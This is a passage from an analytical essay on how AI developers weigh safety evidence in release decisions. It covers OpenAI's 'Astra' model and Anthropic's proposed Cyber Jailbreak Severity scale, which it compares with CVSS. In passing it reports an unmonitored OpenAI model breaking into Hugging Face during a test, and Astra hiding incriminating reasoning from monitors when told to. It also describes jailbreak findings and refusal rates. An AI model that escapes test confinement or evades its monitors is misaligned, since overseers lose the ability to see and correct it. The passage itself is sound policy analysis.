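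On a scorecard, this would mean moving the cut-off. The invented model's composite score is 73 under equal weights and 66.1 under the second committee's weights. If a rival's release led the developer to lower the cut-off from 70 to 65, the model would pass under both sets of weights. The committees would then agree on the verdict, but only because someone had already decided how much a rival's conduct should count.

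### The decision to release Astra

OpenAI combined these judgements in its handling of Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal.

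For Critical cyber capability, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements. Whether this complied depends on how one reads "cannot rule out". The halt arguably didn't apply, because OpenAI hadn't yet concluded that Astra was Critical. But according to its Governance Framework, OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. On this reading, OpenAI had to halt development from 7 August unless the new controls already met the requirement.

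Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI considered it a poor fit for the systems the company was now building. One of OpenAI's other unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI hadn't been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. It has since required monitoring for its most capable training runs, which increases computing by roughly 20%.

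By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The evidence was mixed. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a browser and an operating system to attack, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that lacked some normal protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

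Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model. However, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular's findings may differ from OpenAI's partly because OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without public internet access.

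An average of these results would have been hard to interpret. A success proves that a model can do something under the test conditions, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough, so there is good reason to give OpenAI's two successes more weight than Irregular's failures. The two successes still don't settle whether the first condition is met, because it requires success against "many" systems. OpenAI doesn't explain how many would be enough or how it weighed Irregular's findings.

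OpenAI then assessed the safeguards. In tests that used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, up from 59% for the previous model. OpenAI also uses filters in addition to these refusals. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. The published account doesn't give a refusal rate below which the safeguards would have been insufficient.

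Other results pointed in opposite directions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But Astra was better at hiding incriminating reasoning from OpenAI's monitors when told to. The first result suggests that dangerous behaviour is less likely, and the second suggests that it would be harder to detect. OpenAI doesn't say how much less likely the behaviour would have to be to offset a given increase in the difficulty of detecting it.

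OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), it went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers due to follow within days. Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities at first, and OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky.

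A committee that can release a model with conditions has more than two options. Members who disagree about cyber risk can settle on narrower access, though they still have to decide who gets access to what. A small difference in their implicit weights therefore needn't determine whether the model is released fully or not at all.

### What European and Californian law would reveal

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to regulating this judgement. For each major risk, signatories must define what is acceptable, using measurable tiers or, where tiers don't suit the risk, other criteria. They must add a safety margin and decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The code doesn't set the acceptable level or a method for combining the separate risks.

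Signatories must justify their decision in a report to the EU's AI Office. The report must cover the safety margins, the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and how the company made the decision. The public may see only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

California's SB 53 focuses more on publication. Large developers must publish a framework that explains their thresholds and how they review risks and safeguards before a release. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They can redact trade secrets and security details. The law defines catastrophic risk but doesn't set a level of risk that would block a release.

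Neither set of rules requires a developer to state its trade-offs. The AI Office would learn more than the public, but a developer could probably satisfy the code with a well-argued justification without saying how much improvement in alignment would offset weaker monitoring. OpenAI's Governance Framework, written to meet both sets of rules, shows how general the public version can be.

### Explicit weights or committee judgement

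The main argument for explicit weights is that outsiders can check them. Anyone with the scores can recalculate the composite, find the weight at which the verdict changes, and see whether the developer changed the weights between models. Nobody can test whether a committee would have reached a different verdict if it had been slightly less concerned about biological risks. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged the problem in February, when it wrote that confidently ruling out one of its research thresholds required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Executives whose companies profit from releases also make the final decisions, which makes it harder to trust judgements that outsiders can't test.

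Supporters of using judgement rather than a fixed formula can point out that the tests change quickly. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance. It argued that such tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. OpenAI found that one of its older tests of AI research contained problems that models couldn't solve under the test conditions. A fixed formula would have kept counting failures on those problems as evidence of safety.

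But judgement doesn't catch every error. Nineteen days after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected its results on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, because it had set up the test incorrectly. A committee that saw the original figures would have been using the same wrong data that would have gone into a formula.

Published weights would also encourage developers to train to the tests that count most. Keeping test questions secret reduces this problem, and committees face it too, since developers know which results their own executives care about. False precision is a harder objection to answer. In the swing-weighting example, one follow-up question reduced the composite from 70.2 to 68.1, which turned an apparently clear pass into a fail against a cut-off of 70.

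These objections apply much less to using a formula to check a decision than to using one to make it. A committee could decide by judgement and then work out which weights would produce the same decision. If the scores justify release only when everyday harms have half the total weight, the members have either overlooked something or relied on a consideration that the scorecard leaves out, and they could then say which.

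### Practices that follow from the evidence

One remedy is for developers to fix the decision rule before they see the results, as Ali and colleagues proposed for companies adopting generative AI. OpenAI already sets warning scores beforehand. It could also commit to a counting rule, such as treating a model as High if any valid test exceeds its warning score. A counting rule can stay the same when the tests change, so Anthropic's objection to fixed tests doesn't rule it out. When a developer replaces a test, it could publish the verdict under both the old and new sets of tests.

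Dodgson and colleagues recommend sensitivity testing, as does the OECD's handbook for composite indices. For a weighted scorecard, this means reporting the verdict across the range of weights that committee members consider reasonable. The range should come from the members because the percentage of randomly drawn weights that support a verdict can be almost anything, depending on how they are drawn. Hobbs and Meier advise using at least two weighting methods, which would help to show how wide the range is.

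A developer without numerical weights can vary its implicit ones. The table of Astra's biology results varies the counting rule and the list of tests. A similar exercise could show whether the verdict would change without a particular outside evaluation, or if no rival had released a comparable model. OpenAI and Anthropic could publish such a table without revealing dangerous details, because it needs only the number of tests above each line.

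Anthropic already requires its Risk Reports to explain why benefits justify risks and, when rivals' conduct matters to the case, how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. Exact exchange rates between benefits and risks would be hard to defend because people's stated trade-offs vary so much with the question. Publishing the conditions that would reverse the decision is more practical. The EU code already requires signatories to record when their justification would no longer hold, and OpenAI's Governance Framework includes the same requirement.

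For Astra, such a condition might be a minimum refusal rate on cyber jailbreaks, or a maximum rate at which the model evades monitoring. Attackers could learn from published limits exactly how much the developer tolerates, so the developer might share some limits only with regulators or outside evaluators. Writing a limit down before release would make it harder for the developer to relax it quietly if later tests showed that the model had crossed it.

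## The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale as a scorecard in use

Anthropic has proposed adding up scores to judge how serious a jailbreak is, though AI developers don't decide on releases this way. Its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, for informational findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones. The scale rates individual jailbreaks rather than whole models, but a single jailbreak finding can still determine whether a model stays available, as Anthropic learned in June 2026.

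### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to either model, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

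The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how much this mattered. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, quotes Anthropic calling the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", while the administration emphasised that a highly credible partner had reported it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic, whose own product was in dispute, ran those tests itself.

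The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests.

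Anthropic argued that there was no agreed standard for developers to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, or for governments to decide when to act. It outlined the scale on 30 June and published a fuller draft within days, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

### How the score works

The scale has four axes.

| Axis | Question | A low score | A high score |
|---|---|---|---|
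| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | For how many kinds of attack does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort turns it into an attack? | Skilled work and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
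| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? | Months of specialist work, or a confidential report | It is already public |

If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores, and a table converts the sum into a level:

floor = CJS-0 if G = 0, otherwise level(G + B + E + D)

G, B, E and D are the scores on the four axes, in the order of the table. The result is a floor because assessors can raise the final level but can't lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include an output severe enough to need a response by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a combination with other known jailbreaks that makes both worse.

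*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of the published examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of a common database attack, of the kind found in tutorials, is rated CJS-0.

The zero rule is a gate that stops a jailbreak with no capability gain from looking dangerous because of high scores on the other three axes. Gates in a release framework work in the opposite direction, since they stop good results from hiding a bad one. The zero rule also makes the first point of capability gain matter much more than the rest. If every axis runs from 0 to 4, a jailbreak with top scores on the other three axes is CJS-0 when capability gain is 0, but has 13 of the 16 possible points when it is 1 and 14 when it is 2.

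In the Fable 5 case, if weaker models could do everything the Amazon researchers obtained, capability gain would be at or near zero, and at zero no choice of weights could make the finding serious. Someone who thought it was serious would have to dispute the comparison with other models. Measuring harm against what attackers can already do is reasonable, since it isolates what the jailbreak adds. But Anthropic proposed a scale based on this comparison just after using it to defend its own model, so outsiders have reason to examine how Anthropic chooses the baseline.

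The baseline also changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find it then would have had a high capability gain. Today the same output scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw. The baseline therefore depends on what else is available, much as min-max scaling depends on the models in the comparison. If a rival released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of the first model would lose most of their capability gain, even though attackers would be better off.

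### What adding the scores assumes

An unweighted sum gives the axes equal weights if they all have the same range. The following example assumes a range of 0 to 4 for each axis and compares two invented findings. Finding A gives expert-level help with many kinds of attack, but it is hard to use and only a trusted researcher knows about it. Finding B helps attackers only slightly, but it is easy to use and already public.

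| | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding A | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Finding B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

The plain sum makes B more severe. The next table doubles one axis at a time.

| Axis counted twice | Finding A | Finding B | More severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 10 | B |
| Capability gain | 12 | 11 | A |
| Breadth | 11 | 12 | B |
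| Ease of weaponization | 9 | 13 | B |
| Discoverability | 8 | 14 | B |

Doubling the weight on capability gain reverses the order, as does any multiplier above about 1.67, the point at which that axis rises from 25% to about 36% of the total weight. Neither order is plainly wrong. A security team deciding what to fix today might start with B, because attackers can already use it. An official deciding whether a model is too dangerous to leave online might worry more about A. These decisions call for different weights, but the scale gives both people the same scores.

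The choice of axes also affects the ranking. Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how quickly the jailbreak could become a real problem. With equal ranges, speed therefore gets half the weight. If the designers had averaged the two speed axes into one, speed would get a third, and finding A would rank first with 7.5 to finding B's 6.5. Splitting biology into extra rows on a safety scorecard increases its weight in the same way.

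Finding A's total would also rise from 8 to 12, above B's, if someone posted the finding online, because its discoverability score would go from 0 to 4. A low score for a confidential finding is therefore reliable only while the finding stays secret.

### Exponential levels from a simple sum

Anthropic intends each CJS level to be several times more serious than the one below. A sum can produce such a scale if each point multiplies the harm by a fixed factor, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. On this reading, the CJS sum works like an expected-harm calculation, and the gate makes sense because zero gain means zero added harm, whatever the other factors are. A zero on breadth needs no gate because a jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability can still do damage.

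Adding the scores assumes that one point multiplies severity by the same factor on every axis, which is a demanding assumption. Suppose the four levels above CJS-0 divide the sums from 1 to 16 equally, so that each covers four points, and each level is five times as serious as the last. One point then multiplies severity by the fourth root of 5, or about 1.5, and going from the bottom to the top of any axis multiplies it by 5. But when a secret technique becomes public, the number of people who can use it might grow from a handful to many thousands. A fivefold increase would be far too small for that change, and there is no reason to expect it to be right for the other three axes either. Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit", which is fair because its points don't correspond to measured factors.

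Small disagreements between assessors could also change a finding's level. With the same invented limits, finding A's sum is the highest the second level allows, so one more point on any axis would move it into the third. Assessors could plausibly differ by a point on capability gain, because they have to judge how much expertise an attacker would still need. For example, Anthropic says that a jailbreak should score lower if it produces many wrong answers that only an expert could sort from the right ones.

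The floor deals with only half of this problem. Assessors can raise the level if the sum is too low, but if the sum is too high, they have to revise a score on one of the axes. This bias makes sense when missing a dangerous jailbreak does more harm than overreacting to a harmless one, though the withdrawal of Fable 5 showed that overreacting can be harmful too. The rule also gives a developer who wants a low rating more reason to dispute individual scores, especially whether capability gain is zero.

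### The Common Vulnerability Scoring System

Security teams have had a similar tool, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), for about two decades. It rates software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10 and is owned by FIRST, an international association of security response teams. Anthropic cites it as the kind of agreed standard that jailbreaks lack.

Version 3 of CVSS used an explicit formula. For a flaw whose effects stay within one system, it was

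impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × V × K × P × U

score = impact + exploitability, rounded up and capped at 10

C, I and A measure the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. V, K, P and U describe how the attacker reaches the system, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to take some action. A flaw with no impact scores 0 however easy it is to exploit, so CVSS has the same kind of gate as the CJS scale. The worst possible flaw gets about 5.9 points from impact and 3.9 from exploitability. Impact can therefore make up 60% of the total, compared with half for the equivalent pair of CJS axes if all four have the same range.

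The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a Carnegie Mellon University group that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, objected in 2018 that nobody had properly justified this formula. Its inputs are labels such as "low" and "high", which are ordered but don't specify how much worse one is than another, so doing arithmetic on them needs further justification. The same objection applies to CJS scores from 0 to 4, although a simple sum makes the assumption easy to see.

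Assessors also disagree about the inputs. In a 2023 study, Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they scored some metrics inconsistently even for common types of vulnerability. In a follow-up with 59 people, 68% gave the same vulnerabilities different severity ratings than before, an inconsistency that better weights wouldn't fix.

Version 4, published in 2023, replaced the formula. FIRST sorted the millions of possible combinations of answers into 270 groups, asked experts to compare examples from different groups, and used their judgments to rank and score the groups. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4* describes the part of the sorting that covers a flaw's effects on other systems. A flaw is in the top level if it could endanger people's safety, in the middle level if it has a high impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability, and in the bottom level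 otherwise. One high impact counts the same as three because the impacts are not added up.

Experts still make trade-offs when they rank cases, but they do it by comparing whole cases instead of setting constants in a formula. The CJS scale could use the same method on a smaller problem. Its four axes with five scores each give 625 combinations, of which 500 have a capability gain above zero. Experts could compare a sample of pairs, such as findings A and B. If most of them ranked a pair in the opposite order from its summed scores, that would show where equal weights fail. The experts might still disagree with one another, as people do about weights, and they would need to be told which decision the ranking is for.

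FIRST also requires anyone who publishes CVSS data to give the individual ratings along with the score, so that others can see how it was derived (*Common Vulnerability Scoring System*). The equivalent for jailbreaks would be to publish all four axis scores with each CJS level. An official who cared mostly about capability gain could then recalculate the ranking, and outsiders could see when a developer had used its judgement to raise a level.

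### Rival scales and self-grading

Other organisations have chosen different axes or weights. CNAS recommends that the US government judge jailbreaks by universality (how many kinds of request they work for), depth (whether they work in long conversations or autonomous tasks), unlocks (how dangerous the resulting content is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce them). Only diffusion concerns spread, so adding the axes up with equal weights, which CNAS doesn't propose, would give spread a quarter of the total instead of half.

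*Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for generative AI, scores a jailbreak on four weighted inputs: the share of vendors affected (0.25), the share of models affected (0.15), how many subjects the technique works for (0.3) and the quality of the answers (0.3). It then multiplies the total by 10. Its worked example scores 6.95, and equal weights would give 6.92, because the four inputs are all between 0.6 and 0.8. The weights matter more when the inputs differ more. A technique that affects a fifth of vendors and a fifth of models, but works on every subject and produces perfect answers, would score 6.8 with 0DIN's weights and 6.0 with equal ones.

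The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system in November. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to CVSS and reports that it grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. Those criteria closely resemble the first three CJS axes. How the system treats discoverability would matter, because leaving it out of the invented example would put finding A ahead by 8 points to 6. An industry scale could spare developers from translating between one another's scales, but it leaves the companies being graded in charge of the standard.

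In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) support the CJS scale and want versions for other catastrophic risks. Their main complaint is that developers often grade reports about their own models by unpublished rules and have a reputational reason to grade them low. They propose published rules, appeals to an independent expert, and eventually an outside organisation that would receive and grade reports. Both have a stake, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to developers and Gleave runs a nonprofit that tests developers' models before release.

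Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a security practitioner's newsletter, calls the four criteria a solid start but argues that they omit where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model with autonomous access to a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. CVSS has had this problem for years. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that fixing vulnerabilities by CVSS severity alone works no better than picking them at random, and reports that the US cybersecurity agency has stopped basing its repair deadlines for federal bodies on CVSS scores. The agency now uses a method that accounts for whether attackers are already exploiting a flaw. The newsletter favors having an independent standards group own any jailbreak scale, and suggests one whose AI scoring system the newsletter's author helped to found.

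Even an independent, well-calibrated scale wouldn't determine the level at which a government should order a model offline. Anthropic has promised to begin deploying fixes immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks. CNAS lists possible responses, from a patch to a complete shutdown of public access, and says that higher risk warrants a stronger response, but it doesn't match responses to scores. Officials and developers would still have to agree on the cut-offs, ideally before the next incident.
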